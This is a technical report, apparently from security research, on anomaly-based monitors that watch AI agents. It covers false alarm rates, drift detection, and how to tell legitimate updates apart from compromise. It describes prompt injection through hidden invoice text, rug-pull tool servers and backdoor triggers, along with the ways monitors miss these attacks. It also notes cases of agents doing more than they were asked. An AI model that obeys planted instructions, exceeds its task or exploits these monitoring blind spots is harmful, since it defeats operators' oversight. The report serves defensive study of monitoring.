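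The average also combines results that vary widely between models. On GPT-5.1's traces, the detector had a precision of 79.6% and a recall of 85%, which implies that it flagged about 22% of benign runs. In the same example, a company that used only GPT-5.1 would get more than 2,100 false alarms a day, and fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

The detector made no errors on Llama 4's traces, but the study had only 100 benign traces from that model. Even if all 100 had been test runs, a detector with a true false positive rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on them. A rate of 3% would still produce nearly 300 false alarms a day. As a rule of thumb, n benign runs without an alarm rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. To show that a monitor flags fewer than one benign run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 benign runs without an alarm.

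Drift lowers precision further. In the earlier example, a new currency converter raised the invoice monitor's false positive rate from 0.5% to 12.4%. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is harmful and that the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs both before and after the change. Precision then falls from about 15% to 0.7%, and staff would go from reviewing five or six false alarms for each harmful run caught to reviewing 138. The monitor would still flag the same harmful runs, but staff would be much more likely to overlook them.

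### When the monitor checks every action

Some monitors judge each action separately. Dang's Praetor, for instance, can block a single tool call. One false alarm is then enough to interrupt a run, and a long run contains many actions that could trigger one.

If each benign action has a probability q of triggering a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the probability that a benign run of n actions triggers at least one is

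1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.1% and n = 200, this comes to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Other combinations give:

| False positive rate per action | Run of 20 actions | Run of 200 actions | Run of 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

To interrupt no more than 1% of benign runs of 200 actions, the monitor could afford only about one false alarm in 20,000 actions.

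The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. At 0.1% per action, a run of 200 actions has 0.2 false alarms on average. If false alarms tend to come ten at a time, they affect only 2% of runs. Depending on how strongly they cluster, the share of runs with a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, so the 18% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

The clustering of false alarms is less reassuring than it seems, because false alarms caused by a new tool recur in every run that uses it. If the invoice monitor blocked unfamiliar calls, domestic invoices would still go through, but every invoice that needed a currency conversion would fail.

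Readers can't compare false alarm rates per action with rates per run without knowing how many actions each run contains. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, the false positive rate is the share of benign traces that the system fails to let through, however many actions they contain. A monitor with a rate of 0.1% per action may interrupt more work than one with a rate of 5% per run.

### What Snowflake's reviewers found

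The cloud data company Snowflake has published figures from real work. Its detector reads an agent session's messages, tool calls and results in order, looking for dangerous activity. Snowflake ran it on a fixed snapshot of internal data. Reviewers then examined 610 flagged sessions, comparing each original request with the agent's actions, its permissions and the outcome.

They confirmed 21 detections and classed 561 sessions, about 27 for each confirmed detection, as authorised engineering and security work. Another 2 were candidate detections, and 26 needed more context. Precision was therefore 3.4%, and would rise to 8% if all 28 open cases were real.

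Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work whose steps resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Neither the agent's technique nor the detecting model's confidence reliably indicated whether the work was authorised. The confirmed cases included people misusing agents and agents doing more than they were asked. Other controls had already blocked some of these attempts.

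Snowflake designed the detector mainly to find people who use agents for cyber misuse, and it does not compare sessions with a learned profile of normal behaviour. An anomaly-based monitor trained on the same engineers' past sessions might not have flagged their routine permission checks, which would have been common in that data, and might have raised alarms about something else. The 3.4% is therefore not a reliable estimate of an anomaly-based monitor's precision, but it does show that a detector used on real agent sessions can produce the kind of ratio that the base-rate arithmetic predicts.

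Snowflake says the figures don't represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The figures also can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions. The 561 false alarms would be a rate of about 5.6% if there were 10,000 sessions, but about 0.06% if there were a million. Recall is even harder to estimate, because someone would have to look for missed cases among the sessions the detector didn't flag.

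The same page mentions 98.2% accuracy with fast decision models but doesn't describe the test. Accuracy means little when attacks are rare, because if 1% of sessions are harmful, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

### How long an alarm takes to investigate

Investigating the 703 false alarms in Sanna's example at ten minutes each would take 117 hours a day, or the full working day of about 15 people. Real investigations may take longer. In the Abnormal AI survey cited at the start of this report, just over half of respondents said their organisation typically needed at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to completing the investigation and any repairs, according to Help Net Security. IT Brew reports that the survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

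Multiplying 703 by four hours would be wrong because the question covered anomalies of every kind, including suspicious logins by people. The answers also give elapsed time, some of which may be waiting, and include time for repairing damage, which a false alarm doesn't require. An analyst can probably dismiss many false alarms in minutes, though an agent's actions can be hard to judge without knowing what someone asked it to do.

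Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the survey's results. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026) describes one of its products, which sets a baseline for each agent and flags departures from it, so the company gains if security teams feel they lack such baselines. It gains less obviously from their complaints about false positives, so the complaints are perhaps more credible. But they are opinions, and respondents did not report how many false alarms they get.

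A separate survey by SANS, a security training organisation, asked 536 IT and security professionals about AI tools in their own work. *The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 63% of them see significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, with false positives among the common failures. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, says practitioners are far less comfortable letting AI judge behavioural anomalies than classify threats. The survey wasn't about monitors of agents, but its results are a reason for caution about monitors that leave part of the judgement to a language model, as TraceAegis does.

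### Two high rates and their origins

Papers on agent security repeat two striking figures, false positive rates of 66.7% and 29.3%. Neither comes from an anomaly-based monitor.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a false alarm rate of 66.7% and lists the detector as a classifier built from decision trees. The figure comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026), where the detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters. Del Rosario fine-tuned it on 80,851 examples, many of them about attacks, and then had it label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labeled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious.

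The model labelled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious and the other 5 suspicious, so it cleared none of them. The false positive rate is 66.7% if only "malicious" labels count as alarms, and 100% if a "suspicious" label also sends a trace to an analyst. The model labelled 9 of the 15 malicious traces malicious and 6 suspicious, so it hardly distinguished the two groups. With only 15 benign traces, the 95% confidence interval for the 66.7% rate runs from about 42% to 85%.

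The model mistook an ordinary report job, which queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, for data theft, and a routine software release for an attempt to gain extra privileges. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. That estimate looks too high, since about 19,000 examples came from general datasets on helpfulness and factual accuracy. But those examples are not traces of agents at work, and a shortage of benign traces could well have led the model to treat any sequence of several steps as a threat. The same model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, so the knowledge test was a poor predictor of how well it would monitor an agent.

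The 29.3% comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote five general rules in a formal logic, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data to someone else. They then applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). The 95% confidence interval for the benign-run figure is 22.0% to 37.8%.

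The AgentDojo traces don't record approvals, so the condition that would have excused a risky action could never be met, and the rules fired on every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. They consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 29.3% correctly but omits this explanation, so a reader could easily assume the figure applies to formal rules in general.

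The breakdown by type of task is more useful than the average. The rules fired on 79.2% of benign runs in banking, where legitimate work is largely payments, and on 11.1% in travel. A change in task mix of the kind described earlier, such as from mostly travel to mostly banking, would therefore multiply false alarms.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection* measured performance when the test includes tasks that are new to the detector. It used RAS-Eval, a public dataset in which agents carry out 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching the web. The dataset has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response or both.

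Zavrak compared metadata features with content features. The metadata features were the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments that doesn't reflect their meaning. The content features were numerical representations of the meaning of the arguments and responses.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attacked session above every benign one has an AUROC of 1.

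The usual random split assigns individual sessions to the training or test data at random, so sessions from the same task end up in both. Zavrak compared this with a split by task, which put 70% of the tasks in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test. Both splits used the same classifier, a neural network that represents each session as a graph of tool calls.

| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
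|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With metadata alone, the classifier lost most of its apparent skill on new tasks. Zavrak attributes this to the classifier having learned to recognise the tasks, since each uses its own set of tools. Performance fell less with content features, which makes sense because these attacks mostly changed the content of the calls, not their order.

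The number of false alarms a monitor raises depends on its threshold, so AUROC alone does not determine it. On new tasks with content features, XGBoost and a random forest, both classifiers built from decision trees, had almost the same AUROC (0.975 and 0.974). At the standard threshold, XGBoost flagged 7.1% of benign sessions and the random forest 19.1%. The random forest still had the better F1, 0.972 against 0.958. Attacked sessions outnumber benign ones by six to one in this dataset, so false alarms barely affect F1. In a deployment with few attacks, XGBoost would have the better F1.

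The neural networks flagged between 10.7% and 17.8% of benign sessions on new tasks. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, all the classifiers had false positive rates between 21% and 31%, even though the sessions were split randomly into training and test sets.

The next table puts this section's main results on a common scale. The last column applies each detector's error rates to a deployment where 1% of runs are harmful.

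| Detector and test | Benign runs flagged | Harmful runs caught | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that knows which of six models is running | 7.1% | 93.0% | 12% |
| XGBoost on content features, new tasks | 7.1% | 92.7% | 12% |
| Random forest on content features, new tasks | 19.1% | 96.6% | 5% |
| Hand-written approval rules on AgentDojo | 29.3% | 70.1% | 2.4% |
| Language model trained mostly on attacks | 66.7% | 60.0% | 0.9% |

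None of these detectors learned only from benign runs. Zavrak came closest, with a version trained first on unlabelled benign sessions and then on labelled examples. With content features and 1% of the labels, its AUROC on new tasks was 0.547, close to guessing, and it needed about half of the labels to pass 0.9. This counts against the idea that benign sessions alone are enough. However, Zavrak used them to train the network's internal representation and did not measure how far new sessions lay from a profile, so an anomaly-based monitor might do better.

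A flaw in the data could also have inflated the content results. The benign sessions came from eight models, but all the attacked sessions came from one, GLM-4-Flash, so a classifier could have learned some of that model's style and treated it as a sign of attack. Zavrak showed that the metadata did not reveal which sessions GLM-4-Flash had produced, but could not rule this out for the content because too few benign sessions came from that model to test it. If the classifier did learn the style, it would raise more false alarms for an operator who used GLM-4-Flash.

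### A test that includes change

New tasks are only one of the changes described in the previous section, and RAS-Eval does not specify the order in which they would arrive. The TraceAegis test included no changes. Sanna advises retraining every quarter and after each major model update, but leaves it to future work to measure how quickly detection gets worse. Snowflake's review covers a single snapshot. An operator who wants to know how a monitor will behave six months after training would need a different kind of test.

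Such a test has to keep the runs in chronological order. Suppose the company with the invoice agent introduces the currency converter in July. If a tester shuffles the year's runs before splitting them into training and test data, some runs with the converter end up in the training data, the profile learns the new pairs of calls, and the measured false positive rate stays near 0.5%. If the tester instead trains the monitor on January to June and tests it on July to December, the rate is 12.4%, which is what the operator would have experienced.

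A single false positive rate for the whole test period can also hide a short rise in false alarms. If the monitor flags 0.5% of benign runs for 50 weeks and 12.4% for the two weeks after a change, the average for the year is just under 1%, even though about one benign run in eight would have been stopped or sent for review in those two weeks. Evaluators should therefore report the rate for each week or month since training, alongside a dated log of new tools, revised prompts and replaced models, so that readers can match a jump with its cause.

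The same record gives the recovery time, which is how long the false positive rate takes to return to its earlier level after a change. The tester also has to measure recall throughout the recovery, because false alarms can stop either when the monitor has learned the new behaviour or when somebody has raised the threshold so far that the monitor misses attacks too. The tester can distinguish these cases only if the test data from that period includes attacks.

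A good test also needs harmful changes that resemble the benign ones. Zheng and colleagues built such pairs for a related problem, in which data change after an agent reads them but before it acts. In one pair, an agent is about to release a database snapshot that has passed validation. In the benign version, another process updates an audit field, which raises the record's version number from 17 to 18 but leaves the snapshot fit for release. In the harmful version, the number also rises from 17 to 18, but because the snapshot has since failed validation.

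They tested three safeguards on sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation, with 1,600 benign changes for each safeguard:

- One blocked the action if anything in the system had changed. It blocked 100% of the actions that were still safe.
- One blocked the action if the record's version number had changed since the agent read it. It blocked 80%.
- One checked again whether the conditions for the action still held. It blocked none.

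All three prevented every unsafe action that the declared conditions covered, so they would have scored equally well on a test with only harmful changes. The third missed all five additional hazards that its conditions did not cover.

These safeguards check the state of the data and do not learn a behavioural profile, so their rates don't apply to anomaly-based monitors. The 80% also reflects how Zheng and colleagues composed the test. Of the 1,600 benign changes, 1,280 raised the version number, and the second safeguard blocked all of these and none of the others. When changes arrived at random instead, the share of attempts that a version check blocked needlessly ranged from 0.2% to 45.5% across settings, depending largely on how many other processes were changing the data and how long the agent took to act. A false positive rate measured under change is therefore meaningful only alongside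 the amount and kind of change.

For the invoice agent, a matching pair could start from the revised prompt, which tells it to email the accounts department before large payments. In the benign run, the agent follows that instruction. In the harmful run, hidden text in an invoice makes the agent email the supplier's bank details to an outsider before it pays. Both runs contain send_email followed by schedule_payment, a sequence absent from the old profile. If a monitor flags both, it has detected a change, but this is not evidence that it can recognise an attack.

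Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to tests of this kind. Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections of recorded agent runs and found that they rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. Without timestamps, nobody can train a monitor on earlier runs and test it on later ones. The group proposes a standard trace format with twelve fields to supply the missing information. The tests would also need months of runs from an agent whose operator wrote down every change, which a format alone won't provide.

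## How can a legitimate change be told apart from a compromised agent?

A monitor may flag both an email that the company told its agent to send and one that an attacker's hidden text made it send. To tell them apart, somebody has to work out whether the agent's behaviour has changed, what caused the change, and whether anyone entitled to authorise it did so. Statistical tests are good at detecting change, but they provide much less evidence about its cause and none about whether it was authorised.

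*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. Participants said drift was difficult to detect, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

### Comparing two periods

The simplest test compares a reference window, a set of runs from a period the operator trusts, with a window of recent runs. Suppose 40 of the invoice agent's 500 reference runs ended with a question to the accounts department, and 65 of its 500 recent runs did. This increase from 8% to 13% might be due to chance.

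The operator can check this with a permutation test, which pools the 1,000 runs, splits them at random into two groups of 500, records the difference between the groups and repeats this thousands of times. If nothing has changed, the real difference should be similar to those from the random splits. Here only about 1.3% of the splits give a difference of 25 runs or more in either direction. This share is the p-value, and by convention a value below 5% counts as evidence of a change.

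The same procedure works for other features. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes using a chi-squared test to compare how often an agent calls each tool, and counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of calls into another. Like a profile, a test can only find changes in the features it uses.

*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied a two-sample test to anomaly-based monitors of networks and computer logs, before tool-using agents were common. Its system, OWAD, compares the monitor's old scores with its new ones. Raw scores tend to bunch together, so OWAD first converts each score into its rank among the scores of known normal data. It then sorts the old and new scores into two histograms, measures the distance between them, and runs a permutation test on that distance. On network traffic with a known shift, the test missed the shift when run on raw scores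 (p = 0.13) but detected it when run on converted scores (p close to zero).

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on 18 weeks of logs from a Chinese power company's control systems. On one device, false alarms rose from 45 in week 1 to 1,027 in week 9, and on another from 68 to 3,071. OWAD detected both shifts. On a third device, false alarms rose from 14 to 79 by week 18, but OWAD reported no shift because the p-value was 0.257. It may have missed this shift because its test compares the whole distribution of scores, while false alarms come only from the extreme end.

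Given enough data, any test of this kind will also detect changes too small to matter. With 100,000 runs in each window, for example, a rise from 8.0% to 8.4% has a p-value of about 0.1%. And an operator who repeats the test will eventually get a false alarm. With one independent test a week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any change is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

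### Betting that something has changed

A sequential test allows the operator to look after every run. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe one in which the monitor gambles imaginary money on there having been a change. It starts with 1 euro and, before each run, bets on some feature that it expects to have become more common. Its wealth E after run t is

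E_t = E_{t−1} × (1 + λ × r_t),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet, and r_t is the feature's value in the new run minus its average before any change.

Suppose the monitor bets that runs of the invoice agent will end in a question, with λ = 0.5. The earlier average is 0.08. A run that ends in a question therefore multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 1.46, and any other run multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.96. As long as 8% of runs end in a question, the average factor is

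0.08 × 1.46 + 0.92 × 0.96 = 1,

so the monitor can't expect to make money. If a new model starts to end 30% of its runs that way, the wealth grows quickly:

| Share of runs ending in a question | Runs | Questions | Wealth in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, as before | 50 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 70 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 164 |

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if nothing has changed. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 euros therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check.

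The weakness of a single bet is that the monitor loses money while it waits. After 1,000 ordinary runs with 80 questions, it has less than a tenth of a cent left, and a real change would take much longer to show. The monitor therefore stakes a fresh euro at every run and adds up the wealth from all the bets:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ × r_t), starting from M₀ = 0.

The guarantee for this total is weaker. False alarms will eventually happen, but if nothing changes, the average number of runs before the first is at least 1/α. With 1,000 runs a day, a threshold of 1,000 euros could mean a false alarm every day or so, while with 30,000 euros the first false alarm takes at least 30 days on average. The higher threshold adds little delay in detecting a change because winnings compound. In the example, a bet placed at the moment of the change would reach 1,000 euros after roughly 80 runs and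 30,000 after roughly 120.

The bound assumes that runs are independent and that the feature's average before the change is known. In practice the monitor estimates that average from a calibration set of earlier examples, and the proof holds only in the limit as that set grows. In simulations by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms at or below the guaranteed rate. The independence assumption is a bigger problem for agents, because one tool outage can make a hundred consecutive runs retry the same call, and the monitor would count them as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

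### An AI scribe before and after an update

An operator rarely knows in advance which feature will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues let the monitor choose a new feature before each observation, which keeps the bet fair if the choice depends only on earlier observations. One version trains a classifier on embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. Another uses a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions about the texts. When the researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%, the version with questions detected the change faster than their other adaptive monitors, and it found the right question.

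Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also tested the method on a real deployment, an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, that drafts notes on rheumatology visits for clinicians to edit. The vendor updated the scribe's model on 25 February 2026 and gave no details beyond the date. The researchers took 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, and drew streams of clinicians' edits from them. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than monitors with a fixed measure.

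The questions also showed what had changed. The average share of notes with a "yes" fell from 79% to 60% for questions about unneeded content in the drafts, such as introductory sentences that clinicians deleted. For questions about clinical corrections, the share rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. Many rheumatologists said the drafts had become better organised and less padded.

So the monitor had raised an alarm about what seems to have been an improvement. Clinicians had to make that judgement, since a harmful update with the same effect on their edits would have set off the same alarm. The researchers warn that a language model may pick out a feature that only accompanies the real cause. The scribe only wrote text, so the case doesn't show how fast the method would detect a change in an agent's tool calls.

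### Why a drift test cannot establish authorisation

A drift test analyzes traces, which don't record who was authorized to request what. If the company's revised prompt and an outsider's planted text give the invoice agent the same instruction, the traces are the same, and so is the test result. Han and colleagues accept this limit for OWAD, saying that an anomaly detector can't distinguish normal drift from a real anomaly, so people have to label some of the new data.

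A test on traces alone also cannot detect real drift, such as the lowered limit for unapproved payments, because the traces do not change.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, demonstrated the problem on a payment-fraud classifier, not an agent. Banks may wait weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. Until then they can monitor only proxies, such as the distribution of the classifier's inputs, the distribution of its scores and its uncertainty. Solozobov combined these three proxies and applied them to about 590,000 real transactions, with one 30-day window as the reference and five later windows for monitoring.

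| Artificial change | Inputs changed? | Windows in which the proxies detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to three input features | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and some labels flipped | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | No | 0 of 5 |

The corrupted labels reduced the apparent fraud rate to 0.2% in the last window, compared with 3.4% in the original data, while the inputs stayed the same. None of the proxies uses the labels, so their readings were exactly the same as without corruption, and their score of zero was inevitable. A more sensitive detector that also ignored the labels would have scored zero too. The two perfect scores are less informative, because Solozobov injected the noise and it pushed the measure of input drift far beyond its normal range.

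Solozobov recommends regular checks against confirmed outcomes. The equivalent for an agent would be to compare a sample of its actions with the rules and approvals in force when it took them.

### Matching a change to the release record

Once a test has detected a change, the obvious next step is to check what the company released around the time the new behaviour began. The operator has to estimate that time, because the test needs to accumulate evidence before it raises an alarm. This is fairly easy for a sudden change and much harder for a gradual one.

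When releases are frequent, a change in behaviour soon after a release is weaker evidence that the release caused it. Suppose the operator counts a match if the new behaviour began within 12 hours after a release. With two releases a week at random times, an unrelated change would match one by chance about 13% of the time. With 20 releases a week, which is plausible for an agent that depends on many tool servers, this rises to about 76%. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues summarise complained about both rapid vendor releases and poor visibility into third-party applications.

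The record may also be incomplete. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was absent from all eight runs in June. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but a result of exactly zero in every run might also indicate a fault in the test.

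*ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly compared MCP tools with a reference made when each tool was admitted. After 69 days, a tool that lists directories appeared to have changed completely, but the server was the same and the difference came from a rename on the computer that ran the test.

*ProbeID* also suggests looking at how a change develops over time. Replacing a component produces a single, lasting step, while the output of a live service may fluctuate. For example, a weather tool's distance from its reference moved between 0.48 and 0.71 without a trend. A step is therefore a reason to check for a replaced component. But an ordinary release also produces a step, so the pattern can't show whether anyone authorised the replacement.

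### Running old and new versions on the same tasks

If the operator still has the old version, a controlled comparison is better evidence than dates. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of the drift between consecutive versions:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Here x is a request from a fixed test set, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, refusing or carrying out an action. D is the share of requests for which the two versions choose different types of outcome. The operator can inspect those requests, since a difference is not in itself a failure. D doesn't measure changes within the same type of outcome, so if both versions make a payment but to different accounts, they count as agreeing.

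Language models also vary from one run to the next, so the operator should first run the old version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version of a GPT model gave different outputs when rerun in 2.8% of cases in one measurement and 7.0% in another. If two runs of the invoice agent's old version differ on 5% of requests, and the old and new versions differ on 6%, the update has probably changed little.

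Without this baseline, random variation is easy to mistake for drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure as the cause, but a single failure could also be random variation.

*RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. Running both versions on both sets, in a sandbox where no real money moves, helps to locate the cause:

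| What the replay shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The new version behaves differently even on old tasks | The update |
| Both versions behave differently on recent tasks | The tasks or the data in them, including planted instructions |
| Only the new version behaves differently, and only on recent tasks | A new function that only those tasks need, or a backdoor whose trigger appears only there |
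| Neither version reproduces the change | The live tools, the model provider or the monitor itself |

A replay can miss a compromise if no test request contains a backdoor's trigger, or if a malicious server behaves normally in a sandbox. When the operator reaches the model through a provider, the old version may no longer be available for the replay.

### Checking a tool against its description

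Another kind of evidence comes from comparing what a tool does with what it is supposed to do. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes this comparison at three stages for agents that use MCP servers.

Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield has a language model write test calls from the tool descriptions, using no real user data. The model judges whether each result fits the description, and MCPShield rejects the server if too many results do not.

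MCPShield confines a running tool to permitted files and network addresses and records what the tool does. A language model then reviews any suspicious effects within the permitted area.

In its last stage, MCPShield checks for drift. It treats a server's first calls as a baseline and has the language model compare recent calls with them at regular intervals. If the model rates the drift as serious enough, MCPShield rejects the server.

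The MCPShield evaluation covered 76 malicious servers and six language models. On average, agents resisted 10% of the attacks without MCPShield and 95% with it. Drift arises in the "rug pull" attacks, in which a server behaves well at first and turns harmful later. No unprotected agent resisted any of the 16 rug-pull variants tested.

| Model used | Rug pulls stopped | Stopped by the drift check | Benign servers wrongly rejected |
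|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 27% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 18% | 19% |
| MiniMax M2 | 84% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 25% | 29% |

The drift check's numbers are low partly because it runs last, on only the attacks that the earlier stages let through. With DeepSeek, those stages stopped 80% of the rug pulls, and the drift check caught 17.5 of the remaining 20 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, it caught only about one in seven of those left. These shares are imprecise because only about two to six of the 16 attacks in each run reached the drift check. With every model except GPT-4o-mini, the confinement stage stopped more rug pulls than either of the other stages. Confinement requires knowing only which files and addresses a server may use, not whether the server has drifted.

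The abstract mentions avoiding false positives, but MCPShield rejected between 12% and 29% of benign servers with three of the six models. The percentages suggest that the test included only about 17 benign servers. More importantly for drift, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report no results for benign servers that had changed after the baseline. The experiment therefore shows that MCPShield can stop many harmful changes, but not that it can distinguish them from legitimate updates.

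A description is also a weak test of whether a change was authorised, because the server's maintainer writes it. If an update adds a function that copies invoices to an outside address and the description says so, the tool matches its description even though the company never agreed to the copying. A harmless update may also fail the check if its description is outdated. MCPShield's second stage also requires the operator to run the server locally, because a remote server's effects on files and networks normally can't be observed from the agent's side.

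### When the compromise arrives with the release

Release records can help because most changes in an agent's behaviour have innocent causes, and a matching release usually identifies one. How much a match should reassure the operator depends on how the agent might have been compromised.

Suppose that 95% of legitimate changes begin within 12 hours after a recorded release. If the company makes two releases a week, an unrelated compromise matches one 13% of the time, as calculated above. A match then multiplies the odds that the change is legitimate by 0.95 / 0.13, or about 7. With 20 releases a week, the factor falls to 0.95 / 0.76, or 1.25, which is hardly any evidence. If the compromise arrives inside the updated component, it always matches a release, so the factor is 0.95 and a match is no evidence that the change is legitimate.

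A rug pull delivered as a software update is a compromise of this kind. The release record correctly shows a new version of the server and may include the name of the employee who approved it, but that employee approved what they believed the update contained. Comparing the old and new versions wouldn't clear the update either, because it would confirm only that the update caused the change, which is true whether the release is legitimate or malicious.

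Release records are more useful if they state what should change as well as when. When the company adds the currency converter, the entry could say that the agent will call convert_currency on foreign invoices, between the supplier lookup and the payment. The operator can then check new behaviour against the entry. Emails to a new outside address or conversions on domestic invoices wouldn't match it, even if they began within minutes of the release. This check still fails if the compromise stays within the expected change, for example if the new converter returns a false exchange rate and the agent overpays a supplier. The sequence of calls would then match the entry, and the operator would have to check the rate against an independent source.

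## How can a profile be updated after a legitimate change?

Suppose the operator has checked the currency converter's release entry and is satisfied that the new behaviour is legitimate. The invoice monitor will keep flagging every run that uses the converter until its profile is updated. Update methods differ in how soon the false alarms stop, how much new data they need, and which behaviours the profile forgets, meaning behaviours the monitor used to let pass and now flags.

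Somebody has to admit the flagged runs to the profile, for instance by approving all those that match the release entry. If, as a safeguard, only runs that the current profile accepts were added, the invoice monitor would never learn the converter.

### Retraining and sliding windows

To retrain from scratch, the operator replaces the old profile with one built from runs recorded after the change. By the earlier rule of thumb, a behaviour with frequency p needs about 3/p runs to appear with 95% probability. At 1,000 runs a day, a variant of the conversion step that occurs once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about three days to collect. Rebuilding a profile of the original size takes 5,000 runs, or five days, and in that time the old profile raises about 620 false alarms instead of 25.

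A profile trained only on runs since the change will lack any behavior the agent hasn't repeated since then. If the operator retrains in July, the year-end procedure will look abnormal in December. Training on old and new runs together avoids this, but it keeps all the old behavior in the profile, so if a release replaces a risky step with a safer one, the monitor will still accept the risky step.

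A sliding window keeps the latest N runs and drops the oldest as each new one arrives. With N = 5,000 and 1,000 runs a day, the window is fully replaced every five days, and nobody has to choose a date for retraining. After a sudden shift in a feature, the window's average moves linearly toward the new level and is halfway there after 2,500 runs. The profile loses any behavior that has not occurred in the last 5,000 runs, so the year-end procedure drops out again within the first week or so of January.

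### Moving averages

An exponential moving average needs no stored runs at all. The profile holds an average μ of some feature, and each new run with value z moves it a small step:

μ_t = (1 − a) × μ_{t−1} + a × z_t.

The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. If the feature jumps to a new level and stays there, each run closes a share a of the remaining gap. After n runs the average has absorbed

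1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

of the shift. Suppose the invoice agent's payments averaged 2,000 euros and now average 3,000. With a = 0.01, μ rises to 2,010 euros after one payment of 3,000 and to about 2,634 after 100 of them.

| Learning rate a | Runs to absorb half of a shift | Runs to absorb 95% | Random scatter of the average, relative to single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 7% |
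| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 2.2% |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 0.7% |

The last column is √(a / (2 − a)), which assumes independent runs. It shows the drawback of a fast average, which also follows chance variation and so makes the monitor's profile fluctuate.

An old run's weight shrinks with each new run but never reaches zero. At a = 0.01, a run from 1,000 runs ago has 0.004% of the weight of the latest one. Because the method stores no runs, the operator can't remove one that later turns out to have been an attack.

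A single average also works badly when only some runs change. If 12% of runs use the converter and the rest stay the same, the average settles about 12% of the way towards the new behaviour, however long the monitor operates. A profile that also tracks the spread of past runs will widen until it includes the new ones, but it will then also cover the space between the two groups, where there have been no benign runs.

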